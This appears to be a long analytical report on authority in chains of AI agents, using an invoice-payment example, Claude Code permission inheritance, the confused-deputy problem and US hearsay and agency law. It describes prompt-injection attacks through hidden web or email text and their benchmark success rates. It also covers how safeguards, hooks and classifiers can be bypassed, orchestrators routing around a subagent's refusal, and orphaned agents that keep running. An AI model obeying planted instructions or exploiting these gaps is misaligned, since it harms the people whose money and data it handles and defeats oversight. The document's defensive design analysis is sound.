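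A very simple scale avoids the problem but loses detail. Bhardwaj's analysis uses four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. Any two levels are easy to compare, but payments of €80 and €80,000 could both count as "write".

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach instead of listing its allowed actions, because agents take actions that nobody thought to list. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. They also reuse the organization's existing access rules, which record who may see which documents. These rules give document work a ready-made ordering but are less helpful for payments, where the same action on the same account may be fine at €700 and forbidden at €950.

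The problem gets worse when a grant crosses from one company's system to another's. Wei and Xiong show that if the receiving system can't express a restriction and drops it, it will permit more than the sender intended. Unlike a missing permission, a missing restriction doesn't cause a visible failure. The receiving system should therefore refuse a grant if it can't express every restriction, even when it can interpret all the permissions.

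### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Attenuation limits each agent's scope, but harm can come from a combination of actions that are all within scope. Suppose the company also lets one subagent update suppliers' bank details. A fraudster sends an invoice with new account details, that subagent updates the supplier's record, and the payment subagent pays €700 into the new account. Both subagents stayed within their scopes, which were narrower than that of the assistant as a whole.

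*Bounded Agents* addresses this with a list of forbidden combinations of actions. The system checks each proposed action against the history of the whole session, including other agents' actions. If the list forbids paying a supplier after changing bank details, the system blocks the payment even if a different agent made the change. The paper proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that the list covers every such outcome and stays fixed during the session, and that the system checks one action at a time. If two agents acted at the same moment, the system might check each action against a history that lacked the other.

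The proof depends heavily on the list of forbidden pairs being complete. On InjecAgent, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With a single pair removed, 39.9% succeeded. A list of pairs also misses some longer sequences, such as reading a confidential document, writing its contents elsewhere and then sending the copy internally. To catch these, the system can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more steps. An attacker can still split the steps between two sessions, because each session starts with an empty history.

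These rules apply to types of action, which makes them blunt. A ban on payments after a change of bank details would also block payments to every other supplier for the rest of the session. To allow for legitimate work, the person who starts a session can lift the ban on a pair by declaring a task that explicitly needs both actions. If Dana asks the assistant to update bank details and then pay the invoices, that declaration could remove the protection from the very task that needs it. (Bans on longer sequences have no such exception.)

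### Parallel subagents with one budget

Suppose Dana adds a total budget of €3,000, and the orchestrator starts three payment subagents and tells each of them about it. If each treats the €3,000 as its own, together they can spend €9,000. This is the same mistake as in the London trip example. The theorem doesn't prevent it, because each subagent's limit equals the original limit, which makes every handoff a valid attenuation. The comparison checks whether a grant allows a given effect and never adds up the amounts. The blast-radius proof in *Bounded Agents* has a similar gap. It follows a single line from the user to a subagent and counts what a child's parent has already spent, but not what the child's siblings spend.

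The simplest solution is to divide the budget and give each subagent €1,000. The total then cannot exceed €3,000, and the subagents don't need to communicate. The drawback is that a subagent with two €600 invoices can pay only one of them, even if the others have finished and left most of their shares unspent.

Wei and Xiong instead use a shared ledger. Before making a payment, a subagent reserves the amount, and the ledger accepts the reservation only if the total of reserved and spent money stays within the budget. Checking and reserving must be one atomic step. Suppose €2,300 of a €3,000 budget is already reserved or spent, and two subagents want to pay €600 and €500. If the steps are separate, both may see €700 available and go ahead, bringing the total to €3,400. With an atomic step, the first reserves €600, and the second finds only €100 left and has to stop.

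The total stays within the budget however many subagents there are, because it starts there, each accepted reservation keeps it there, and a completed payment only moves money from "reserved" to "spent".

If a payment request times out, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. The subagent should retry with the same identifier so that the payment service can detect a duplicate. The ledger counts the amount as spent until the outcome is recorded. If a subagent can't reach the ledger, it must not pay.

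A budget for one task also doesn't limit the number of tasks. Someone with a budget of €3,000 per task could spend €30,000 by splitting a large purchase into ten tasks. To prevent this, the company needs a rolling budget for each person across all their tasks. For a few subagents with predictable costs, dividing the budget is probably good enough. A ledger becomes worthwhile when costs vary or subagents start their own subagents, but it is another service that has to stay available.

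### Limited damage and lost intent

An agent can stay within every limit and still do something its principal didn't want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's catalogue page. Hidden text on the page tells it to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places 40 orders with the remaining vendor, at 20% above the market price, before the monthly review. It is entitled to place orders. A lower spending limit would reduce the loss but would not make the agent choose the better quote.

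They also estimate how much intent a chain loses through ordinary misunderstanding. If each step preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the loss after k steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. At 3% per step, the loss is 14.1% after five steps and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes losses at different steps are independent.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) uses the same multiplication for the reliability of a chain, but calls independence an idealization and gives a bound that holds without it. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which here is 15% after five steps and 30% after ten. If the same requests confuse every agent, the loss stays at 3% however long the chain is. Some overlap of this kind is plausible when all the agents run on the same model. Without the independence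 assumption, the estimated loss could therefore be slightly higher or much lower.

The assumption of a constant 3% rate is a bigger problem. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested orchestrators that delegated reading to subagents, using document stores with misleading content planted in them. Delegation added no errors when the subagent was the same strong model as the orchestrator, but it did with weaker subagents, and across eight pairs of models the effect grew with the gap in strength. In three further document stores, the orchestrator made no errors when it read the documents itself, but delegation produced errors in 8, 10 and 14 cases out of 20. The error rate at one step can therefore be zero or more than half, depending on the agent. These errors came from planted content and appeared in reports going back up to the orchestrator, so they are weak evidence of how often an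 honest orchestrator garbles a user's instructions on the way down. But they are a good reason to doubt any single rate for all steps.

Losing 14.1% of an intent also has no clear meaning, since Dana's €800 limit either reaches the payment subagent or doesn't. The formula gives the probability that something has gone wrong by a certain step, but Darapaneni and colleagues interpret the result as a share of the original intent.

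A check at each step that caught half of the errors would cut the effective error rate per step from 3% to 1.5%, and the loss after ten steps from 26.3% to about 14%. Attenuation doesn't make errors less likely. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend it because it keeps the loss at any step within the scope of the first grant, though they list whether this works in real chains as an open question. For example, if the payment subagent misunderstands which invoice to pay, an €800 ceiling limits the cost of the mistake to €800.

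Checking intent is much harder than checking scope. *SentinelAgent* compares the text of each subtask with the user's original request, using a small language model that detects contradictions. Off the shelf, this model caught only 1.7% of malicious delegations in text from government settings. The system also overrides a detected contradiction if the subtask contains words typical of normal work and no suspicious keywords. A fraudulent payment request would often meet both conditions.

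*Bounded Agents* has the person who starts the session declare which resources and types of action the task needs, and the system blocks or flags everything else. To test this, the researcher inserted an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The declaration cut the success rate of manipulation attacks, such as altering a scheduled payment, from 90.5% to 12.1%, though the agent also completed somewhat less useful work. Of the 18 attacks of any kind that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task. An unwanted €700 payment to supplier B would be in that group, because the declared task already includes paying supplier B.

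## When a subagent may do what its orchestrator may not

A falling trust ceiling limits the authority a subagent gets through its orchestrator, but the subagent can also get authority from other sources. Suppose the company keeps a payment log that only the payment subagent may write to. Neither Dana nor the orchestrator can edit the log, but the subagent adds an entry whenever it pays an invoice for them. This breaks no rule, because the company owns the log and chose who may write to it.

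### Authority that does not pass through the orchestrator

| Source | Who grants it | How the subagent can know of it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The operator, or a user who sets up the agent | Settings or standing instructions that the orchestrator cannot edit | Whoever set it changes it; finishing a task does not end it |
| Direct instruction | A principal, within their own authority | A message or approval that the software delivers as the principal's own | The action or task is complete, or the principal withdraws it |
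| Credential | The owner of a resource, such as a bank | The subagent holds it and the owner's service accepts it | It expires or the owner revokes it |
| Review role | The operator | Standing instructions, and software that holds actions until the review | The operator removes the role |

Configuration tends to last longest, and it can grow unnoticed. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments, with no new code deployed. They would require fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's description. Who wrote the configuration also matters. Claude Code lets users install plugins that include subagents, but it ignores any permission modes, tool servers or hooks (scripts that run at set points, such as before a tool call) in those subagents' definitions. Anthropic cites security, and the restriction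 makes sense because a plugin's author is neither the operator nor the user.

A Claude Code user can open a subagent's transcript and type instructions directly to the subagent, so the orchestrator can't rephrase them. The user can also answer a subagent's permission prompts. However, if the user answers a background subagent's prompt with a choice that lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. If Dana's approval of €950 invoices worked this way, it would also cover the orchestrator and all its other subagents. It would be better for her to approve only the single payment.

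A bank's key lets the payment subagent make payments, but it doesn't mean Dana has agreed to any of them. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the identity that lets software log in from the authority to act, which they say a system should grant only after evaluating the user, the policy and the specific call. They also point out that a credential can remain valid after its task ends.

Reid and colleagues add that if someone withdraws a permission during a long task, the system must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start would miss the change. They also describe orphaned instances, which keep running after someone has terminated their supervisor. A payment subagent with its own credential could easily become one, since it can keep working without the orchestrator.

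For example, the company could add a review subagent that compares invoices with purchase orders and can hold any payment, including one the orchestrator has ordered. The orchestrator could send work to this subagent but not overrule it, and the subagent could not pay anyone.

### Freedom to refuse and freedom to act

Declining to act uses nobody's authority, so a subagent can do it without a grant. The payment subagent can refuse to pay €950, or €700 if the invoice looks like a duplicate. If the refusal is a mistake, the supplier may have to wait, but the company still has its money.

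This freedom covers only the subagent's own actions. Holding another agent's payment, cancelling a completed one and freezing a supplier's account are all actions, even when the motive is caution, so the checking subagent needs a role from the company to take them. Stopping halfway can also cause trouble, so if the payment subagent has sent the money but not yet written the log entry, it should write the entry before it stops.

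Claude Code makes it easier to stop an action than to allow one. In its auto mode, a separate model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. If the user says "don't push", meaning Claude should not upload code to a shared repository, the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. According to Anthropic, only the user can lift this boundary, and Claude cannot lift it by judging that a condition has been met. But to clear a blocked action, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

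Hooks follow the same pattern. A hook's denial blocks a call in every mode, but a call that a hook allows must still pass the rules that deny actions or require a prompt. Boundaries that users state in conversation are less dependable, because the classifier rereads them from the transcript each time and can lose one when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

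A refusal achieves little if the orchestrator can get around it. When safeguards stopped a subagent, Claude Code used to tell the main agent to do the work itself. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic changed the message to tell the agent to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user. This is an improvement, but a narrower prompt might leave out the detail that caused the refusal. In the invoice chain, the orchestrator might also send the same invoice to a second payment subagent, so the company should record refusals where every payment subagent can see them.

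Claude can resume a subagent that Claude stopped, but if the user stopped it, Claude Code blocks Claude's messages to the subagent until the user resumes it.

The classifier reviews subagents and can block a task before the subagent starts, or individual actions while it runs. When the subagent finishes, the classifier can only attach a warning to its report, which still reaches the orchestrator. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user. The classifier can also approve actions, which is more dangerous than blocking them because a mistaken approval lets the action through, while a mistaken block causes a delay. He and colleagues saw this happen when a reviewer mistook an agent's text for the user's approval.

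### What a Claude Code subagent inherits

A permission mode determines what an agent may do without asking. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In acceptEdits mode, the agent may edit files in its working directory without asking. In plan mode, the agent researches and proposes changes, and the user normally approves the plan before the agent edits anything. In bypassPermissions mode, the agent may do almost anything without asking.

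A developer can set a mode for each subagent, but the mode of the main conversation determines whether that setting takes effect.

| Main conversation | Subagent's own setting | Mode the subagent runs in | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | acceptEdits | Plan | The orchestrator's restriction also binds the subagent |
| Manual | acceptEdits | acceptEdits | The subagent has more latitude than the orchestrator |
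| Manual | bypassPermissions | Manual | The subagent's wider setting has no effect |
| bypassPermissions | Manual | bypassPermissions | The subagent loses its narrower setting |

A Claude Code subagent can have more latitude than its orchestrator. If the main conversation is in Manual mode and the subagent is in acceptEdits mode, the orchestrator has to ask before editing a file and the subagent doesn't. The extra latitude comes from whoever wrote the subagent's definition. If a developer wrote it, the grant is independent of the orchestrator. But Claude can write these definitions too, and Claude Code starts using a new one within seconds. In Manual mode, the user would normally have to approve the edit that creates the definition file. That approval then grants the extra latitude, which the user may not realize if they don't read the line that sets the permission mode.

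Inheriting a permission mode can limit what a subagent may do or expand it, depending on the mode. Plan mode acts as a ceiling. Anthropic explains that subagents inherit it so that handing work to one doesn't get around the user's review of the plan. Inheriting bypassPermissions expands what a subagent may do if someone had set it to ask first.

This is defensible because the user chose bypassPermissions for the session, so no agent has more latitude than the user gave. But somebody also chose the subagent's narrower setting, perhaps because that subagent reads untrusted web pages, and inheritance discards that choice. A ceiling that combined the two limits would keep the stricter one. Anthropic warns that subagents may be less constrained than the main agent, and that inheriting this mode "grants them full, autonomous system access". For a subagent with a narrower setting, inheritance is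 better described as "expansion".

The rules have become somewhat stricter. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation listed bypassPermissions, acceptEdits and auto as modes that a subagent inherits and cannot override. The current version adds plan mode to the list. Since version 2.1.267, Claude Code also ignores bypassPermissions in a subagent's own definition. Subagents still inherit the permissive modes.

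Claude Code's documentation has also been wrong about inheritance. It once said that subagents started by dynamic workflows would run in acceptEdits whatever the session's mode. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* (2026) reports that in version 2.1.168 these subagents instead inherited the session's mode, including bypassPermissions. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors and tested only one version, but its finding is a good reason to test an inherited limit before relying on it.

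A developer can restrict one subagent, whatever the session's mode, by limiting its tools. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives the example of a documentation reviewer with only reading and searching tools. A subagent without editing tools can still change files if it has access to the shell.

A hook allows finer control. Anthropic's example lets a database subagent run queries that read data and blocks those that write it. A hook could enforce the €1,000 payment limit in the same way, and it would still run in bypassPermissions mode. However, if the hook is part of a project's subagent definition and the user hasn't marked that folder as trusted, Claude Code runs the subagent without the hook. Claude Code also ignores misspelled field names without reporting an error, so a misspelling also leaves the subagent running without the restriction.

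### The confused deputy

The main objection to giving a subagent its own authority is that someone else may steer the subagent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example, a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system in about 1977. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

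Hardy argues that the code that wrote debugging output was correct until the system's operators gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own license, and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because some users had good reasons to send output to another directory and other files besides the billing file were sensitive.

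In a chain of agents, a confused deputy is an agent that has a permission and uses it for another agent that lacks it, because it takes the request for a legitimate instruction. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to this, since developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Surapani and colleagues add that a model's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, and that the hostile request can be hidden in an ordinary document. They trace the problem through an invoice task:

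1. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that its own task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms who the caller is, but it can't tell that an email led the orchestrator to exceed what the user had delegated.

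The fourth step is the main problem. The user allowed everything that happened before it, and the only check after it succeeds. The step can happen without an attacker, since an honest summary can drop a restriction. *MasDrift* (2026) cites a case in which a subagent's recursive delete command destroyed most of a user's home directory.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its access to a resource on behalf of the user who started the task, when that user lacks access. In the paper's example, a user with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative access supplies the list. The agent should have acted with the user's permissions instead of its own.

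On its own, this condition can miss the invoice attack, because the user who asked for a summary may well have the right to make payments. Dana can approve invoices up to €2,000, so a €950 payment passes a check that compares the subagent's permissions with hers. But she hasn't approved this invoice. The check must compare the subagent's permissions with what she granted for the task, which is often much less than she could have granted.

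### Separating the subagent's limit from the requester's

One reply to the objection is that the subagent's own grant limits what it can ever do, while the requester's authority limits what it may do for a particular request. The payment subagent has a €1,000 limit, so it can't pay €1,200 for anyone, and under Dana's original request it may pay only up to €800. Its higher limit doesn't entitle the orchestrator to direct a €1,000 payment, just as the compiler's license didn't entitle a user to overwrite the billing file.

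Tymshare tried a version of this by adding a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file. An attempt to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things to protect. The invoice chain already has the company's authority, Dana's and the bank's.

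A compiler's programmers can also specify in the code which authority it uses, whereas a model might choose the wrong one after reading a persuasive email. Software outside the model should therefore make the choice. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), for example, a monitor uses grants derived from the user's authorization to check every operation that moves data.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which avoid the choice. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that uses this approach all the way from the user to the tool.

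Taken literally, the reply would stop the compiler from recording its statistics, because the user had no right to write to that file. The payment log raises the same problem. In both cases the program does a job for its owner while serving someone else, so its own permission should be enough. That is safe only if the requester can't influence where the program writes. The name of the statistics file was built into the compiler, and the orchestrator shouldn't be able to choose which log the subagent uses or whether it makes an entry.

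A subagent may also offer a narrow service based on information the requester can't see. Suppose managers may ask an agent whether a planned hire fits the salary budget. To answer, the agent has to read confidential salaries, which it couldn't do with only the manager's permissions. The personnel department can solve this by granting managers the right to ask the question and get a yes or no. Similarly, the orchestrator can't make a payment but may request one. It needs authority to request the effect, but it doesn't need direct access to the resource. Such services still need a limit on repeated questions, because a manager who tried many different figures could work out the salaries.

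The bigger difficulty is that the subagent needs information about what the requester may ask for. In the fourth step of the invoice attack, the finance subagent lacks this information because the orchestrator left out the read-only limit. The subagent can't safely treat a missing limit as "no limit", so it should pay nothing unless the request comes with a grant that covers payments.

### A new grant from an independent authority

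*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that delegated authority never expand "unless an independent authority explicitly grants additional scope". *DelegateGuard* allows no such exception within a chain of delegation. That works when all the authority comes from the user, but it doesn't fit the payment log, because Dana can't pass on a permission she never had. Under Sharma and Shah's rule, the company can grant that permission directly. Their architecture proposal offers no evidence of how well the rule works in practice, but the exception is sensible.

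A grantor is independent only if its authority doesn't come from the orchestrator or the request the orchestrator is working on, and the orchestrator can't write or edit the grant. A second agent often fails this test. If the orchestrator asks another of its subagents to approve the €950 payment, the approval adds nothing, because that subagent is also working under Dana's €800 limit. The checking subagent gets its role from the company, but that role only lets it hold payments, so its "no objection" doesn't raise the limit either.

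Who has to give the new grant depends on which limit blocks the payment. For the €950 invoice, Dana's approval is enough. For a €1,200 invoice, Dana would have to approve the amount and the company would have to raise the subagent's €1,000 limit. Asking the company through the orchestrator wouldn't be enough, because the reply would be another relayed claim.

Sharma and Shah would record the source of each authority, its scope, and how long it is valid. This is useful when a subagent has several grants. Suppose the company also lets the payment subagent pay overdue electricity bills up to €1,000 without a request from any employee. If Dana cancels her request, the subagent must stop paying her invoices but can keep paying the electricity bills. It can tell which payments to stop only if it records which grant each one relies on.

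A standing grant like this one can also reintroduce the confused deputy problem. Suppose the orchestrator reports that a €950 electricity bill is overdue. The company's grant allows the subagent to pay it, although the orchestrator could not have ordered the payment. But if the report is false, the orchestrator has caused a payment it had no authority to order. The subagent should therefore check the amount and due date with a source chosen by the company before paying, and send the money only to the account in the company's records.

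## How courts treat second-hand claims of authority

Courts face a version of the payment subagent's problem whenever a witness repeats what an absent person said. US federal courts handle it with the hearsay rules. Agency law covers when one person's claim to act for another binds the other. Lawmakers and judges developed both with people in mind, so they can offer ideas for agent chains but don't govern them.

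### What counts as hearsay

Rule 801(c), in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what the statement asserts. Rule 802 bars such statements unless a federal statute or another rule allows them.

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on automated legal reasoning, gives two examples of how hearsay depends on what a statement is used to prove. If a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, this is hearsay when it is used to prove that Tom was in town. Arthur's remark, in English, that he thought Mary robbed the bank is not hearsay when it is used to prove that Arthur knew English, because the remark shows this whether or not Mary robbed the bank.

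*Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) reprints the notes in which the drafters of the federal rules of evidence explained their distrust of hearsay. A witness can make errors of perception, memory or narration. Some writers add sincerity, which the drafters considered an aspect of the other three. Courts try to expose these errors by having witnesses testify under oath, in person and subject to cross-examination, which the drafters gave the most weight. If a witness repeats Susan's claim that she saw Tom, a lawyer can ask the witness whether she heard Susan correctly, but can't ask Susan, who isn't testifying, whether she saw Tom or someone who looked like him.

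An orchestrator can fail in all of these ways. The subagent can question the orchestrator, but this is a poor substitute for cross-examination. An orchestrator that has accepted a forged approval from an email will probably give the same answer each time, because the forgery is still in the text it is working from.

A recent change to Rule 801 shows the importance of being able to question the speaker. Under an order that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress, since December 1, 2026, a witness's earlier statement that contradicts their testimony can serve as proof even if they did not make it under oath, because they are in court and can answer questions about it. The definition of hearsay has not changed.

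### Orders, approvals and reports of approvals

Some statements matter because somebody made them, whether or not they are true. Statements that themselves affect legal rights, such as an order or the acceptance of an offer, are not hearsay. The drafters' notes call them "verbal acts". The same reasoning covers statements that explain why somebody acted. The notes cite a case in which customers' letters of complaint were evidence of why a car dealer lost its franchise, regardless of whether the complaints were fair.

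"Pay the invoice" is an order, which can't be true or false. "Dana approved the invoice" reports an event and is useful to the subagent only if that event happened. The table treats the orchestrator as a person whose messages a party offers in court.

| Words | What a party wants to prove | Hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana: "I approve €950 for supplier B" | That her words raised the limit | No, the words are the approval |
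| Orchestrator: "Pay supplier B €950" | That it gave the order | No |
| Orchestrator: "Dana approved €950" | That Dana approved | Yes, one layer |
| Orchestrator: "Dana approved €950" | Why the subagent paid | No |
| Orchestrator: "Dana says her manager approved €950" | That the manager approved | Yes, two layers |

A genuine order has no effect if the sender had no right to give it. The subagent knows that the orchestrator told it to pay €950, because it received the message, but the orchestrator may have had no right to give that order. If the orchestrator wrote "I approve €950", the message would be a verbal act, but the orchestrator still couldn't raise Dana's limit. If a subagent classified messages only by their grammar, an attacker could therefore easily fool it by rewording a doubtful report as a confident order.

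The subagent also needs a reliable way to receive Dana's own words. A court would want a witness who heard her say "I approve," or a record of it, even though the statement is not hearsay.

### A separate reason for every layer

Under Rule 805, a court may admit hearsay within hearsay only if each statement in the chain qualifies for an exception. The comment on Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805*, a state rule with nearly the same wording, gives the example of a nurse who notes in a hospital record what a patient said. The court needs a basis for admitting both the patient's statement and the nurse's. The comment adds that a statement in the chain may be admissible because it isn't hearsay. When the orchestrator reports "Dana approved €950", Dana's approval is a verbal act, not hearsay, so only the orchestrator's report needs an exception. If a second agent passes on that report, the second agent's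 message needs an exception too.

According to the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay*, a chain in which every layer qualifies is as trustworthy as a single layer of hearsay. This overstates the chain's trustworthiness, because the chance of at least one error usually grows with every retelling. Rule 805 sets a minimum standard for each layer but doesn't limit the number of layers, so a designer who used it for a long chain of agents would have to add a limit.

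A model that applied the rule would also have to notice each layer of second-hand reporting. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to label each source in a chain of up to six steps. Four of the 12 models made no mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini called 41 of 60 relayed reports first-hand even when the researchers listed who had told whom. Having software record each handoff is safer than expecting a cheap subagent to reconstruct the chain from prose.

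Jiao and colleagues define hearsay differently from the law. They count a report as testimony if its source established the fact directly, and as hearsay if it came through someone who did not. By their definition, an orchestrator that received Dana's approval itself would be giving testimony when it reported that approval. Under Rule 801(c), the same report in a person's message would still be hearsay, because the sender didn't make the statement while testifying at the trial.

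### An agent's word about its own authority

The closest legal parallel to a relayed approval is Rule 801(d)(2), which lets a party use an opponent's statements against it. This includes statements by people the opponent authorized to speak on the subject, and by its agents or employees about matters within their jobs. Suppose supplier B sues the company for €950 and offers a message in which an employee wrote, "Dana approved this, and I'm authorized to pay it." The message counts against the company only if the employee had the relevant role, and the message may be the main evidence of that role.

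Under the rule, the court must consider the statement, but the statement "does not by itself establish" the speaker's authority or the scope of the relationship. The supplier needs other evidence, such as a job description or earlier dealings with the company.

The payment subagent's evidence is circular in the same way. The orchestrator may order a €950 payment only if Dana approved it, and the only evidence that she did is the orchestrator's own message. By analogy, the subagent should consider the message but also look for evidence of her approval that doesn't come from the orchestrator.

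Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that the Supreme Court requires only a preponderance of the evidence for such preliminary facts, meaning they are more likely true than not. The orchestrator's message could easily meet that standard on its own, but it would still not be enough under Rule 801(d)(2), which requires some evidence besides the speaker's own claim. That requirement is a good answer to the argument that "probably true" should be enough to release the money.

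The parallel isn't exact, because the limiting sentence is about the speaker's own authority, while "Dana approved" is also a claim about Dana. If other evidence showed that the employee's job included reporting approvals, the court could use the message as proof that Dana had approved. Likewise, a subagent would have a reason to rely on an orchestrator's reports of approvals if the company had given the orchestrator that job, but the company would have to assign it directly.

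### Apparent authority and legal subagents

Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's influential summary of US agency law, excerpted in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a person has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the person may act for a principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Actual authority also depends on a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but the belief is the agent's own, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out. An agent can't create either kind of authority just by claiming to have it.

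The best argument for paying the €950 is that the company itself placed the orchestrator between its employees and the payment subagent, presumably to pass on their requests. This supports the belief that the orchestrator is allowed to relay ordinary requests, but only weakly supports the belief that it is allowed to report changes to an employee's limit. The argument would be stronger if the company had knowingly let the subagent pay on such reports for months.

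Even then, apparent authority mainly protects outsiders. It could let a supplier hold the company to a promise that an agent had no permission to make, but it wouldn't excuse the agent, which has a duty under section 8.09 to act only within its actual authority. The payment subagent works for the company, so it can't decide whether it should pay by asking whether the company would be bound afterwards.

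Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If the company stops an agent from dealing with a supplier, it should tell the supplier as well as the agent.

Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. OpenAI similarly allows a model to create subagents only with explicit authorization. But the legal term doesn't fit the payment subagent well, because the company configured it directly. It is more like a second employee whom the company has told to take instructions from a colleague. Section 8.09 requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from people its principal has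 designated, so the orchestrator's right to instruct the subagent extends only as far as the company's designation.

None of these rules treats software as a legal agent. Kleinberger (2011), in an agency law textbook, writes that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies ideas from agency law to AI systems but notes that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to the principal's control. A human agent who appoints a careless subagent may also have to compensate the principal. An orchestrator has no assets, so somebody at the company has to take on that responsibility.

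### Second-hand statements that courts accept

The drafters of the federal rules thought it would be foolish to exclude all hearsay, because imperfect evidence is often the only evidence. They also decided against letting judges weigh each statement individually, partly because that would make rulings hard to predict. They kept the traditional list of exceptions while acknowledging criticism that it was bulky and did a poor job of separating good hearsay from bad.

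The exception for routine business records is the most useful one for the invoice chain. Under Rule 803(6), someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. Keeping such records must be a regular practice of the business, and a qualified witness or a certificate must confirm these conditions. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation was untrustworthy.

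Suppose the company's approval system writes an entry whenever an employee approves an invoice. An entry for Dana's €950 approval would meet the spirit of these conditions. A note by the orchestrator in its own working file would not, even if it wrote such notes regularly, because the subagent needs to check whether the orchestrator is reliable.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in the records that agent software keeps. In all 16 frameworks examined, only the software running the agent wrote the record. In one test, the researchers made such a program omit or invent messages in 28 runs while computing a seal designed to reveal later changes. The seal verified every time because nobody had altered the false record after the program wrote it. The paper calls a record backed only by its own writer hearsay, "after the courtroom rule".

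An approval record should also identify what Dana was asked to approve, including the supplier and the amount. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that an agent can name one of its own actions "refund-81-approved" even if a person only approved reading a file. A bank receipt can't show that Dana agreed to a payment. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark for merchants who sell to AI agents, treats a payment processor's record as evidence of the payment's amount, recipient, time and status.

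A statement isn't admissible as proof of what it says just because it appears in a business record. If a supplier emails, "Dana approved this by phone," and the company files the email, the file can show that the email arrived. But the supplier had no duty to the company to record approvals accurately, so the supplier's claim about Dana needs a separate justification under Rule 805.

Missing records can also be evidence. Rule 803(7) allows a party to use the absence of an entry to show that an event did not happen, if the business regularly recorded such events. If every approval above €800 must go through the company's system and there is no entry for supplier B, the subagent has good reason to doubt the orchestrator. If Dana sometimes approves invoices in a chat, the missing entry is much weaker evidence.

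Rule 807 is a fallback for statements that fit none of the listed exceptions. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and it must be better evidence on the point than anything else the party offering it could get with reasonable effort. If Dana is at her desk, the orchestrator's report would fail the second condition even if the orchestrator is honest, because asking Dana would produce better evidence.

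Other exceptions, in Rule 804, apply only when the original speaker is unavailable. A party can't use these exceptions if it wrongfully kept the speaker away to prevent their testimony. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator that stops the subagent from reaching Dana shouldn't benefit from her silence.

### When a bank may act on an unauthorized order

Payment law sometimes makes an order binding even though the customer never authorized it. Section 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact, covers orders that a customer sends to its bank. In the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-202*, an order is effective as the customer's own, "whether or not authorized", if four conditions hold:

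- The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders.
- The procedure is a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders.
- The bank accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure.
- The bank also complied with any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricts which orders it may accept.

Whether a procedure is commercially reasonable depends on the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and the practice of similar banks and customers. A procedure adequate for €80 payments may be inadequate for €80,000 ones. If the customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable.

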